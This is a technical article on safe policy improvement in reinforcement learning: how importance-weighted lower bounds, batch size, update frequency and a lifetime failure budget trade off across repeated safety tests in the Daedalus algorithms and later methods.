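# How often to test and how much to change: update frequency, batch size and the cost of lifetime safety guarantees in policy improvement

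## Background: one safety test, and a long series of them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves its decisions by taking actions and recording the rewards that follow. The system acts by a *policy*, a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation, and it learns by replacing one policy with another. In most practical uses, a policy is already in place, and its replacement may be worse. Safe policy improvement is a family of methods that test each new policy statistically before adopting it. They adopt the policy only if existing data show, at a confidence level the user has set, that it will meet a required standard of performance.

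Each such test has a small chance of accepting a bad policy, and a system that tests every week for years takes that risk hundreds of times instead of once. Testing less often, with more data per test, keeps the total risk down and makes each test more precise, but the system then spends longer using a policy it could have improved.

Our running example is a website that chooses advertisements, as in much of the original work. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses a simulator trained on records from the website of a Fortune 50 company with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. The simulator describes each visitor by 31 numbers. At each step, the system picks one of two classes of advertisement and receives a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, for up to 20 steps per visitor. The record of one visitor's states, actions and rewards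 is a *trajectory*, and data is counted in trajectories. The *return* of a trajectory is its total reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 (here, one can divide the number of clicks by 20), and a policy's *performance* is its expected return. If the system picks each class half the time, only about 0.38% of its choices lead to a click, so more than nine in ten visitors never click.

The trajectory follows a visitor across visits because a policy can change how often people come back. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car maker's site. Showing a discount on a car right away may win a click or lose the visitor for good, while showing a finance offer first and the discount later may bring more visits and more clicks over the whole trajectory.

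The *baseline* is the performance level below which a policy counts as bad. It can stay fixed at the first policy's level or rise as better policies replace earlier ones. A fixed baseline suits a company that wants assurance that automatic tuning will not leave it worse off than before.

### Judging a new policy from old data

The site could learn the performance of a new policy by running it, but if the policy is bad the damage is then already done. The alternative is to reuse trajectories from the old policy. These come from the wrong distribution, since the old policy showed some sequences of advertisements more often than the new one would and others less often. The *importance weight* corrects for this. It is the ratio of a trajectory's probability under the new policy π′ to its probability under the policy π that produced it:

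w = Pr(τ | π′) / Pr(τ | π) = ∏ₜ π′(aₜ | sₜ) / π(aₜ | sₜ)

The second equality makes the method practical. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and factors that describe the visitors (who arrives, who clicks, how their features change afterwards). The visitor factors are unknown, but they are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio. Only the action probabilities remain, and the operator can look these up.

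Suppose the old policy picked each class of advertisement with probability 0.5, and the new one would pick the first class with probability 0.6. A visitor who saw the first class 12 times and the second 8 times gets the weight 1.2¹² × 0.8⁸, or about 1.5. With the counts reversed, the weight is about 0.3. Multiplying each return R(τ) by its weight gives the *weighted return*, and its average over the old policy's trajectories equals the new policy's performance:

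Σ Pr(τ | π) × [Pr(τ | π′) / Pr(τ | π)] × R(τ) = Σ Pr(τ | π′) × R(τ)

The identity requires the old policy to give some probability to every action the new one might take. Otherwise, the estimate tends to be too low, which is harmless for a safety check.

An unbiased estimate can still be far off on any one data set, so the operator needs a lower bound. The Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality gives the simplest one. If n independent weighted returns all lie between 0 and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ

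performance ≥ (average weighted return) − b × √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

The value of b can be enormous because the ratios are multiplied over many steps. Thomas and colleagues therefore cap every weighted return at a threshold, which they choose using a separate 5% of the data. Capping can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the true mean. They compared the inequalities on 100,000 trajectories of mountain car, a standard benchmark in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to leave a valley. The average weighted return was 0.191. Chernoff-Hoeffding gave a 95% lower bound of about −5.8 million, which is useless for a quantity that cannot be negative. The capped inequality gave a bound of 0.154.

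Student's t-test and the bootstrap give tighter bounds, but each needs an extra assumption. The t-test assumes that the average is normally distributed, and the bootstrap assumes that resamples of the data accurately represent the real distribution. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, call an algorithm "safe" if it uses the capped inequality and "semi-safe" if it uses either of the others. They tested all three methods on artificial data with a long upper tail, allowing an error rate of 5%. The inequality made no errors in 100,000 trials, a sign of how conservative it is. The t-test's error rate started below 5% and approached it as the samples grew, while the bootstrap's stayed at about 5% throughout.

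In a *safety test*, the operator computes a lower bound on the new policy's performance that holds with probability 1 − δ, and accepts the policy if the bound reaches the baseline. The *per-test failure probability* δ is the largest allowed chance that one test passes a bad policy.

### The single-update algorithm

A test needs something to test, and the search for a promising policy draws on the same scarce data. The algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* divides the data between the two jobs:

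1. Put one fifth of the trajectories in a training set and four fifths in a test set.
2. Use the training set to select one *candidate policy*.
3. Compute the lower bound on the candidate's performance from the test set. If it reaches the baseline, return the candidate; otherwise return "no solution found".

For each policy, the search in step 2 uses the training data to predict the lower bound that step 3 will compute, given the size of the actual test set. Among policies likely to pass, it selects the one with the highest predicted performance. If none is likely to pass, it selects the one with the highest predicted bound. A poor search makes "no solution found" more frequent but does not weaken the guarantee, because the candidate must still pass on data that the search did not use.

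Splitting the data matters because selecting and testing a policy on the same data can raise the chance of failure above δ. *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas's (2015) doctoral dissertation, illustrates this with two bad candidates. The operator tests both on the same data and adopts either one that passes. Each has a chance of up to δ of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes can reach 2δ, or 10% where the operator meant to allow 5%. A real search compares far more than two policies and selects those whose performance the data happens to overstate most. When Thomas selected and tested policies on the same data in preliminary experiments, the error rates were well above the permitted level.

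Statisticians can correct for multiple comparisons of this kind, but each correction means the individual tests need more data. This may be unavoidable in a drug trial, where there are several symptoms to check. Policy improvement needs only one good policy, so Thomas tests only one.

### What the guarantee covers

An algorithm is safe in Thomas's sense if the probability that it returns a policy worse than the baseline is at most δ. The baseline, δ and the policies that gathered the data are fixed, and only the trajectories are random. This does not mean that a policy returned by a safe algorithm is at least as good as the baseline with probability 1 − δ.

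Thomas's counterexample is an algorithm that returns "no solution found" with probability 1 − δ, whatever the data, and otherwise returns some policy. It is safe because it returns a policy with probability δ, and so returns a *bad* policy with probability at most δ. But if the baseline is set above the performance of the best possible policy, every policy it returns is bad. With δ at 0.05, a thousand runs would return "no solution found" about 950 times and a bad policy about 50 times.

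If an algorithm returns a policy in a fraction r of its runs, the chance that a returned policy is bad is at most δ/r. At δ = 0.05, this bound is 5% for an algorithm that always returns one, 10% for an algorithm that returns one half the time, and 100%, which is no protection, for an algorithm that returns one in a twentieth of its runs. The guarantee is therefore strongest when the algorithm rarely refuses to return a policy, and how often it refuses has to be measured by experiment. In the mountain car trials of Thomas and colleagues, the algorithm with the capped inequality never changed the policy when it had 50 trajectories, but moved to an optimal one when it had 5,000.

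Conservative policy iteration, an older method, has a stronger guarantee. While the current policy is far enough from the best one, the method will, with high probability, change the policy and improve it. Thomas found that on a small gridworld this method needed more trajectories to make its first change than his own algorithms needed to get close to the best policy. He also calls the comparison unfair, because the analysis of the older method was meant to show how data needs scale, not to serve as a recipe.

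Every version of the guarantee also assumes that the world does not change after the data is collected, which is doubtful in advertising. Theocharous and colleagues estimated the click rate of one unchanging policy over roughly 300,000 episodes on the website of a hotel and entertainment company. The rate fell from about 10% to nearly zero and later climbed most of the way back. A lower bound computed from the early visitors would not have protected against that drop.

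### From one test to a series

A website does not stop after one update. New visitors keep arriving, and the operator can run the single-update algorithm again and again, as Thomas's Daedalus algorithms do. Suppose it runs k tests, each with failure probability δ. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a fact known as the union bound, so

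Pr(at least one bad policy accepted in k tests) ≤ min(1, kδ)

Thomas states the result in this form, as do Theocharous and colleagues. (The 2015 conference paper prints 2δ in place of kδ, apparently a misprint.) The bound does not require the tests to be independent, which matters because the outcome of one test decides which policy gathers the data for the next. It does require each test to keep its own failure probability at δ. Every test counts toward k, even if it returns "no solution found" and leaves the policy unchanged, so such a test still adds δ to the bound.

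With weekly tests at δ = 0.05, the bound on the chance of at least one bad acceptance reaches 1 after 20 weeks, and from then on it guarantees nothing. A bad acceptance is still not certain by week 20. If every candidate were bad and every test failed independently at the full 5%, the chance of at least one would be about 64%, and real candidates are often good, which lowers it further.

Under the per-test guarantee, by contrast, the chance of accepting a bad policy is at most δ on every test, whether it is the first or the thousandth. But an operator who relies on it could expect as many as 50 failures in a thousand tests at δ = 0.05. That may be tolerable for advertisements, where a bad policy loses some clicks until a better one replaces it. Thomas's dissertation opens with the example of a policy for treating a sometimes fatal disease, where even one bad acceptance over the life of the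 system may be unacceptable.

An operator in the second position can set a *lifetime failure budget*, the largest allowed chance that any bad policy passes over the whole run, and divide it among the tests. The simplest way is to divide it equally. With a budget of 0.05 and a year of weekly tests, each test gets a δ of 0.05/52, a little under 0.001, and by the union bound the total chance of failure is at most 0.05. The operator has to fix the number of tests, or at least a maximum, in advance, and each test is much stricter than a single test at 0.05.

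Under such a budget, the designer chooses when to test, how much data to gather between tests, and how large a change to propose. Each additional test leaves less of the budget for the others. The *batch size* β is the number of new trajectories gathered between one test and the next. While a large batch accumulates, visitors keep seeing the old policy's advertisements. For a site with a fixed supply of N visitors, the first two choices are almost the same decision, because testing after every β visitors means N/β tests in all. The *policy step* is the distance between the candidate's action probabilities and those of the policy that gathered the data. A candidate close to the old policy is easier to evaluate from old trajectories but has less room to improve on it.

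## The Daedalus algorithms and their batch size

Thomas and colleagues turn the single-update algorithm into a loop and call it Daedalus, after the father in Greek myth who urged Icarus to be careful. The operator supplies a first policy, a baseline, δ and the batch size β. The published pseudocode and the experiments keep the baseline fixed at an estimate of the first policy's performance.

### One round of Daedalus

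Daedalus keeps a list of accepted policies, which at first holds only the policy the operator supplied. It also keeps a training set and a test set, both empty at the start. Each round has four steps:

1. Use the training set to predict the performance of every policy on the list, and pick the one with the highest prediction.
2. Run that policy for β new trajectories. Put one fifth of them, rounded up, in the training set and the rest in the test set.
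3. Run the single-update algorithm on the two sets.
4. If it returns a candidate, and the candidate's predicted performance is higher than that of every policy on the list, add the candidate to the list and empty the test set.

The loop then goes back to step 1, and it has no stopping rule.

The predictions in steps 1 and 4 come from weighted importance sampling, which divides the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the importance weights instead of by the number of trajectories. This estimate is biased but varies less from one data set to the next. The bias does not weaken the guarantee, because a policy joins the list only if it also passes the safety test in step 3.

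Step 4 needs the second condition because the test compares the candidate only with the baseline. Suppose the first policy performs at 0.2, the current one at 0.5 and a candidate at 0.4. The candidate should pass the test because it is better than the first policy, but adopting it would reduce performance from 0.5 to 0.4. Only the prediction can prevent this, and Daedalus does not guarantee that a newly adopted policy will be better than the current one.

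Step 1 lets Daedalus undo mistakes. If an accepted policy does badly, its own trajectories lower its predicted performance, and Daedalus can return to an earlier policy. But Daedalus makes this choice only between batches, so a bad policy stays in use for at least β trajectories.

With β = 50, each round adds 10 trajectories to the training set and 40 to the test set. If the first three candidates fail, the fourth is tested on 160 trajectories, because the pseudocode empties the test set only after an acceptance. However, when Thomas and colleagues compare Daedalus with its successor, they describe its test sets as "always" of size β. That would be roughly true only if every round ended in an acceptance, and even then each test set would contain 40 trajectories, not 50. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) interpret the loop as the pseudocode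 specifies it, with test data carried over from one rejected candidate to the next.

The choice of β depends on whether each test uses only about β trajectories or, as in the pseudocode, a set that keeps growing until a policy passes. If each test used only about β trajectories, a small β would leave almost no chance of passing in nearly every test. With the growing set, a small β means more frequent tests.

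Reusing the test set after a refusal is sound. Daedalus chooses the next policy to run and the next candidate from training data alone, so the old test trajectories do not influence the new candidate. Successive tests share most of their data, but the union bound also holds for dependent tests.

### Daedalus2 and the bias from old test data

Thomas and colleagues recommend a variant, Daedalus2, which never empties the test set. (They define it as Daedalus without line 12 of the pseudocode, but in their listing line 12 only closes the conditional. Line 11 empties the set, as Theocharous and colleagues state.) Daedalus2 also uses both sets of data for the predictions in steps 1 and 4. Daedalus therefore tests on *fresh* data, gathered since the last accepted update, while Daedalus2 tests on data *accumulated* from the start.

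Until the first candidate is accepted, the two algorithms test on the same data. After that, Daedalus2 continues to use old test trajectories, even though they have influenced the new candidates it tests. Suppose that visitors in the first test batch click unusually often, by chance, on the first class of advertisement. These clicks help a candidate that favours this class to pass. That candidate now runs the site, so the next training trajectories come mostly from the first class, and the next search will probably propose a similar policy. Daedalus tests the new proposal only on new visitors, while Daedalus2 also includes the first test batch and so counts the same chance clicks again.

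Thomas compares this to a scientist who uses the results of an experiment to choose a hypothesis and then tests it on the same results. The weighted returns may no longer be unbiased estimates of the candidate's performance, which the proof behind δ requires. With the capped inequality, Daedalus2 therefore counts as safe only until the policy first changes. Until then, all the data come from the first policy and are unaffected by test results.

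Thomas argues that the bias is small because each test passes on so little information. Its single yes-or-no result decides which policy gathers the next batch, and that batch then affects the next candidate. Information also passes through the broader predictions in steps 1 and 4, but he considers this effect minor too. He does not quantify either effect.

The benefit is easier to calculate. With m test trajectories and a cap of c, the capped inequality subtracts

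7c ln(2/δ) / (3(m − 1))

from the average weighted return, plus a further amount that depends on the variance. The cap is never below 1. At δ = 0.05 and m = 40, which is what one batch of 50 supplies, this term alone is at least 0.22. On Mountain Car, with a baseline of about 0.2, a candidate tested on one batch would need an average of more than 0.42 to pass. In the 2015 marketing experiment, where the plotted returns lie between 0.06 and 0.2, hardly any candidate could pass. After 18 batches, an accumulated test set holds 720 trajectories, and the term falls to 0.012 with the same cap. Daedalus would get there too if every candidate failed, but each acceptance sends it back to 40.

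Judging the gain by the larger count overestimates it somewhat. As the policies improve, the oldest trajectories come from a policy that is less and less like the candidate, and their importance weights vary more.

Thomas and colleagues expect the capped inequality's excessive conservatism to far outweigh the bias. That is believable, since the inequality made no errors in 100,000 artificial trials. But the argument does not apply to the bootstrap, whose error rate was about the permitted 5% in those trials and slightly above it in a million trials in Thomas's dissertation. The bootstrap therefore has no safety margin to offset a bias, and the bootstrap versions of Daedalus2 learned fastest.

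Accumulating data also depends more on the assumption that visitors' behaviour stays the same. Thomas and colleagues mention that companies commonly retrain their advertising policies every day because this behaviour changes over time. Under Daedalus2, a test in the tenth month would still include data from visitors in the first.

### Two views of the batch size

When the application does not dictate β, Thomas and colleagues advise making it as small as possible, ideally 1, while still letting the algorithm finish in the time available. Theocharous and colleagues repeat this advice in 2020.

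The safety guarantee applies to each test separately. Halving the batch size β doubles the number of tests, but each one still has a failure probability of at most δ, so judged test by test, the extra tests don't reduce safety. They also bring the first improvement sooner, because the algorithm can act as soon as the data allow. Computing time limits how small β can be. Every round includes a full search of the space of policies, and the search has to predict the safety test's result for each policy it considers. With the bootstrap, each prediction takes 2,000 resamplings of the data, and cross-validation repeats the search on up to 20 subsets.

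A β of 1 would not work with the published pseudocode. One fifth of a trajectory rounds up to one, so all the data would go to the training set and the test set would stay empty. An operator would have to divide the data differently, for instance by sending every fifth trajectory to training.

In his dissertation, Thomas instead assumes that the application specifies β. He sets it to roughly the amount of data one might expect between two policy updates. For digital marketing this is 25,000 trajectories, a week's data from a small company.

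At δ = 0.05, the union bound on lifetime risk reaches 1 after 20 tests. On such a site, that takes 20 weeks with β = 25,000, but only about seven hours (1,000 visitors) with β = 50. Neither publication uses β to control this risk.

β also determines how soon a bad policy can be replaced. A bad policy that Daedalus deploys serves at least 25,000 visitors on the weekly schedule, and at least 50 on the fast one, before the loop can replace it. Small batches therefore create more chances to deploy a bad policy but let the loop replace it sooner. That may be a good tradeoff for an advertiser, but not where even one bad policy is unacceptable.

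### The experiments

Thomas and colleagues ran Daedalus2, and not Daedalus, on three problems:

- In the gridworld, the system moves up, down, left or right on a 4 × 4 grid from one corner to the opposite one. It loses a point at every step, and an episode lasts at most 10 steps. A hand-made first policy performs at 0.22.
- In Mountain Car, the first policy performs at about 0.2.
- The marketing problem is a simulator much like the one in the running example, built from another company's data.

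The experiments used δ = 0.05 throughout. β was 100 for the gridworld and 50 for Mountain Car, and for marketing it rose from 50 to 100 and then 500 as data accumulated. These values were not tuned and were chosen only to keep the running time manageable. The curves are averages of 100 runs each for the gridworld and Mountain Car and 10 for marketing, and each policy's performance was estimated from 10,000 to 100,000 fresh simulated episodes.

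Each problem had six versions of the algorithm, combining three ways to compute the lower bound with two ways to search for a candidate. One search could propose any policy. The other limited how far the candidate could move from the initial policy, and used cross-validation to set the limit. This second search ran only until the first candidate was accepted, because of its running time.

The bootstrap versions improved fastest, and some guaranteed an improvement after as few as 50 trajectories. When β = 50, this is the first test, which uses 40 test trajectories. The t-test came next, and the capped inequality needed the most data. Limiting the search helped early on, when a free search tends to overfit and propose candidates that look excellent on the training data but then fail. In the dissertation's experiments, the limit often made results worse once data were plentiful, especially with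 the bootstrap. Thomas reports that Daedalus2 found near-optimal policies for the gridworld and Mountain Car within hundreds of trajectories.

Thomas and colleagues also measured how often the algorithm wrongly declared a policy safe. This never happened in the gridworld or marketing runs. On Mountain Car, the rate was below 0.6% for all six versions, compared with the permitted 5%.

They then compared repeated updates with a single one. With 200 Mountain Car trajectories and either the t-test or the bootstrap, a single update reached a mean return of about 0.6, while Daedalus2 without cross-validation reached between 0.7 and 0.86. They attribute the difference to Daedalus2's later trajectories, which come from better policies and so give tighter bounds on policies that are better still. Thomas reports the same pattern in the gridworld with 700 trajectories.

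### Counting the tests

The plotted runs are long enough for the lifetime risk to matter. The table gives the number of tests in each run, which is the run's length divided by β, and the resulting union bound on the lifetime risk.

| Experiment | Trajectories | β | Tests | Lifetime bound at δ = 0.05 | δ per test for a lifetime budget of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld (Thomas and colleagues) | 1,400 | 100 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.0036 |
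| Mountain Car (Thomas and colleagues) | 900 | 50 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.0028 |
| Marketing (Thomas and colleagues) | 3,000 | 50 to 500 | between 6 and 60 | between 0.30 and 1 | between 0.0083 and 0.0008 |
| Marketing (Thomas) | 100,000 | 25,000 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.0125 |

For Mountain Car, the theory allows up to a 90% chance of at least one bad acceptance per run. Limiting that chance to 5% would require a δ of 0.0028 for each test, about one eighteenth of the value Thomas and colleagues used. These figures strictly apply only to Daedalus, because they ignore the bias from old test data in Daedalus2.

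The observed error rates are far below the bounds, but they may understate the risk of failure over a lifetime. The 2015 paper does not specify what the 0.6% is a percentage of. If it comes from the same 100 runs, it cannot be a share of runs, which would be a whole percentage, so it is probably a share of tests. Each version had 1,800 tests, so a rate just under 0.6% would mean as many as ten bad acceptances. These could have occurred in ten different runs, which would make the lifetime failure rate around 10%.

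The marketing result is based on ten runs of each version. An algorithm with a 25% chance of accepting a bad policy in each run would still have about a 6% chance of accepting none in ten runs.

The fixed baseline also makes the later tests easy. By the time Daedalus2 has a Mountain Car policy that performs at 0.8, a new candidate counts as bad only if it falls below about 0.2, and most candidates will be well above that. If the baseline rose with the current policy, many more candidates would be close to it, and these experiments did not measure the error rate in that case. Low error rates on three problems also cannot establish a guarantee, which has to cover problems nobody has tried.

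The comparison at 200 trajectories has a similar gap. With β = 50, Daedalus2 had run four tests by then, each at δ = 0.05, while the single update had run one, so the bounds on the chance of a bad acceptance were 0.20 and 0.05. A fair comparison would run the four tests at 0.0125 each, which for a t-test makes the margin subtracted from the average a little over a third wider. Daedalus2 might still do better. Both methods had 160 trajectories in their last test set, and some of those in Daedalus2's set came from better policies, so Thomas and colleagues' explanation is plausible. But part of its lead may come from the extra risk, and the published results don't show how much.

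### Later loops that vary the batch or limit lifetime risk

Some later methods tie the batch size to the statistics. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), each round runs the current policy for n episodes and uses the resulting prediction errors to set the safety margin for the next policy. The method starts from a permitted error rate α and tightens it to

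α − √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

to allow for the limited sample. The result has to be positive. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this takes at least 150 episodes per round, and with 600 episodes half of the permitted rate is still left. So β has a floor here that has nothing to do with running time.

Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, vary the interval between updates. They call an update harmful if the new policy is worse than the one it replaces, which amounts to a rising baseline, and they limit the expected number of harmful updates over the whole run to ε. The chance of at least one harmful update cannot exceed the expected number, so ε is also a lifetime failure budget. Their method uses earlier learning runs to estimate each possible update's gain and chance of harm, then computes the best update times in advance. The resulting updates are close together while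 learning is fast and steady, and further apart while it is slow or noisy.

In their simulation with the clearest improvements and ε = 0.01, the method captured 82% of the gain from updating at every opportunity, compared with 53% for the best constant interval. A rule that chose when to update but gave every update the same share of the risk trailed the full method by at most 6 percentage points. Choosing when to update therefore seems to matter more than choosing how to divide the risk.

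This does not carry over directly to Daedalus. Zhou and colleagues assume that the choice of policy does not affect the data that train the next one, whereas in Daedalus the policy in use gathers all the data. They also run no safety test when they update the policy. Their schedule meets the budget according to their estimates, but they acknowledge that it can exceed the budget if the estimates are off.

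Tangri and Calliess's Dejavu is the closest successor to Daedalus. Like the Daedalus pseudocode, it keeps its test data after a refusal and discards them after an acceptance. Its safety condition is an upper limit on an expected cost, such as time spent in hazardous areas, whereas Daedalus has a lower limit on return. Dejavu also differs from Daedalus in three larger ways.

Dejavu trains its candidates in a simulator, without any real data from the policy currently in use. This avoids a problem that remains in Daedalus2, where the real data used to test a candidate can also influence its training. An inaccurate simulator makes candidates fail the test more often, but it does not affect the guarantee.

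The batch size is also no longer fixed. Dejavu adds real trajectories in small chunks and tests the same candidate again on the enlarged data after each chunk. Each test is called a *look*. The bound holds at every sample size simultaneously, so the extra looks do not add to the failure probability. Dejavu stops when the candidate passes, when it reaches a data limit, or when a pass within the limit has become unlikely. More difficult candidates therefore get larger batches, without anyone setting β.

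Finally, Dejavu keeps to a lifetime failure budget without fixing the number of tests in advance. It reserves half of the budget for the tests up to the first acceptance, a sixth for those between the first and second, a twelfth for those between the second and third, and so on. These fractions never add up to more than 1, however long the system runs. Dejavu divides each share among all the tests that might be needed before the next acceptance, and the first test gets a quarter of the whole budget.

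When a candidate passes, Dejavu adds that test's share of the failure budget to the next test's. This is valid because the lifetime guarantee covers only whether a bad policy is ever accepted. If the accepted policy is good, the test has used up none of the permitted failures. If it is bad, the guarantee has already failed, and later tests cannot make it fail for the first time. Only refusals use up the budget, so in an unbroken series of acceptances the failure probability available to each test settles at about 65% of the whole budget instead of shrinking towards zero.

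Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated tasks with 20 runs each: a running robot with a speed limit, a robot that must avoid hazards on its way to a goal, and a walk across an icy lake. They allowed a total failure probability of 0.1, of which 0.025 covered the chance that the first policy was already unsafe. Dejavu stayed within this limit on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other methods that remained safe. One of these was the loop of Thomas and colleagues with the capped inequality, which made no unsafe changes but, as Tangri and Calliess put it, "barely moves at all". In the 2015 trials, the same inequality had produced improvements on smaller problems within hundreds of trajectories. Dejavu differs from the older method in its source of candidates, its bound and its batch rule, so the comparison cannot show which of these held the older method back.

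## What one more test costs

Testing more often usually has two drawbacks. Each test gets a smaller share of the lifetime failure budget, and if each test uses only its own batch of data, it also gets fewer trajectories. These drawbacks differ greatly in size, and an operator can often avoid the larger one.

### Dividing the budget and dividing the data

The simplest case has no importance weights. Suppose the operator measures a candidate's returns directly, by running it on some of the visitors, so that every return lies between 0 and 1. Let δ now stand for the whole lifetime budget, so that each of k equal tests gets δ/k. The Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality then subtracts a margin of

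√( ln(k/δ) / 2m )

from the average return, where m is the number of test trajectories in each test. The number of tests appears only inside a logarithm, which is itself under a square root. If the operator splits N test trajectories into k fresh batches, then m = N/k, and the margin becomes a product of three factors:

√( ln(1/δ) / 2N ) × √( ln(k/δ) / ln(1/δ) ) × √k

These are the margin of a single test on all the data, the widening from dividing the budget, and the widening from using smaller batches. The table gives their values for 10,000 test trajectories and a budget of 0.05.

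| Tests | Trajectories per fresh batch | Widening from the divided budget | Widening from the smaller batch | Margin on a fresh batch | Margin at the last test on accumulated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0122 | 0.0122 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.33 | 3.16 | 0.0515 | 0.0163 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.59 | 10 | 0.195 | 0.0195 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.82 | 31.6 | 0.704 | 0.0223 |

Going from one test to a hundred widens the margin by 59% because each test gets a smaller share of the error budget, and by a further factor of ten because each batch is smaller. If the operator tests on accumulated data instead, only the 59% increase remains.

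The last column makes accumulation look slightly better than it is, because it shows only the final test. With or without accumulation, the first of a hundred tests has 100 trajectories and a margin of 0.195. By the tenth test the margin on accumulated data is 0.062, and by the fiftieth it is 0.028. Most of the early tests therefore have little chance of passing anything, but dropping the first nine would narrow the final margin by less than 1%.

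### The smallest gain a batch can certify

A candidate passes if its average return minus the margin reaches the baseline. If its true gain over the baseline equals the margin, it passes about half the time. If the gain is smaller, it passes only when its average in that batch is, by chance, far enough above its true average.

With a hundred tests, each on a fresh batch of 100 trajectories, the margin is 0.195. A candidate that is truly better than the baseline by 0.1 passes only if its average comes out at least 0.095 above its true performance. By Hoeffding's inequality, this happens in at most about one batch in six, and if the returns have a standard deviation of 0.1, it practically never happens. The candidate's chance of passing does not improve in later tests, because each test uses only its own 100 trajectories. The inequality guarantees a pass 95% of the time only if the true gain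 is at least about 0.32.

Turning the formula round gives the batch size at which the margin equals a given gain g:

m = ln(k/δ) / 2g²

Detecting a gain of 0.05 takes about 600 trajectories if there is only one test, and about 1,520 per test if there are a hundred. Halving the gain quadruples both numbers, so looking for small improvements increases the data needed per test much more than testing often does.

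How much this matters depends on the baseline. If the baseline stays at the first policy's level, a candidate's gain includes all the progress since then, so only the first accepted candidate has to clear the whole margin in one step. If the baseline rises, every candidate has to beat the current policy by about the margin. Since performance cannot exceed 1, there is room for at most five steps of 0.195 between the worst possible policy and the best. A system that is already good has only small gains left, so with small fresh batches and a rising baseline it will eventually stop changing even though better policies exist.

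The limit can be severe. On the advertising site, performance is about 0.0038 when the policy picks each class half the time, so doubling the click rate would gain only that much. Under Hoeffding's inequality, certifying that gain takes about 104,000 test trajectories in a single test, or about 241,000 if it is one of 52 weekly tests. A small company with 25,000 visitors a week, four fifths of them in the test set, would have a margin of 0.013 on each fresh weekly batch. Its candidates would need more than four times the current click rate to have an even chance of passing. If the company accumulated data from week to week, it could certify a doubling after about twelve weeks.

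Hoeffding's inequality is a poor choice here because it allows for returns spread over the range from 0 to 1, when almost all of them are 0. A bound that uses the observed variance is much tighter, as the section on repeated looks shows.

### Where a divided budget costs more

Daedalus tests its candidates on weighted returns, which can be far greater than 1. For one of k tests, the capped inequality of Thomas and colleagues subtracts

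7c ln(2k/δ) / (3(m − 1)) + √( 2s² ln(2k/δ) / m )

from the average of the capped weighted returns, where c is the cap and s² is the sample variance after capping. The part under the square root behaves like Hoeffding's margin. In the other term, the logarithm is outside the root, so dividing the budget costs more. The term also shrinks in proportion to m instead of √m, so small batches cost more too.

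Suppose c = 10. Such values are not extreme. If the old policy picks each of two actions half the time and the candidate picks the first with probability 0.6, a trajectory with the first action in 17 of its 20 steps already has a weight of about 11. With m = 100, the term for the cap is

- 0.87 for a single test with the whole budget of 0.05
- 1.41 for one of ten tests
- 1.95 for one of a hundred tests.

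No policy can perform above 1, so with ten or more tests even a perfect candidate could pass only if its average came out high by luck. A single test is hardly better, because the variance term is added to the 0.87. Reducing the cap's term to 0.1 takes about 860 trajectories for a single test and about 1,940 for each of a hundred tests.

Small batches are still the bigger problem. When one test on 10,000 trajectories is replaced by a hundred tests on 100 each, the change in budget multiplies the term by 2.2 and the change in batch size multiplies it by 101. If the tests used accumulated data, the last one would have a term of only 0.019.

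The operator can also lower the cap, which shrinks the term in proportion but removes part of the return. Suppose a candidate's weighted returns are 10 in one trajectory out of twenty and 0 in the rest. Their mean is 0.5, but a cap of 1 reduces it to 0.05. The best cap therefore balances the term against the lost return, and it depends on the sample size. Thomas reads the best cap for each number of samples from a plot of this trade-off. With fewer trajectories or a smaller share of the budget, a high cap adds more to the term, so part of the loss from an extra test can come from a lower cap and the lower capped mean that results.

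The t-test and the bootstrap have no such term, but their assumptions hold less well as the share shrinks. With a few hundred trajectories or more, the t-test subtracts about 1.64 standard errors at a failure probability of 0.05 and about 3.29 at 0.0005, so dividing the budget by a hundred doubles the margin. At 0.0005, the t-test also assumes that the average is normally distributed far out in its tail, where skewed weighted returns fit that assumption worst. With 2,000 resamples, as in the 2015 experiments, the bootstrap's bound at 0.0005 depends on only the lowest resample, before corrections for bias and skew. An operator who divides the budget this finely needs many more resamples, so each test takes more computing time.

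### Looking again at the same candidate

So far each test has had its own candidate, but an operator whose candidate narrowly fails may want to gather more data and test it again. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, explain that an ordinary bound does not allow this because it holds at a sample size fixed in advance, and here the final sample size depends on the earlier data. Each retest gives a bad candidate another chance to pass. With unlimited retests against an ordinary 95% bound, a candidate only just below the baseline would almost certainly pass at some point, because the random swings of an average eventually exceed any fixed number of standard errors.

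One remedy is to treat every look at the data as a separate test and give each a share of the total allowed error probability. This is valid but more conservative than necessary. The average after 1,001 trajectories is almost the same as the average after 1,000, so when one look is wrong, the other nearly always is too. The union bound ignores this overlap and adds the two error probabilities in full.

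A *confidence sequence* is a series of bounds, one for each sample size, that are all correct at once with the stated probability. If L is the lower bound after t trajectories, the two guarantees are:

- ordinary bound: for every t, Pr(L ≤ performance) ≥ 1 − δ
- confidence sequence: Pr(for every t, L ≤ performance) ≥ 1 − δ

*Confidence Horizons* (2026) stresses that the difference is whether "for every t" is outside or inside the probability. A confidence sequence puts it inside, so the operator can check the results after every trajectory and stop by any rule, including "stop as soon as the candidate passes".

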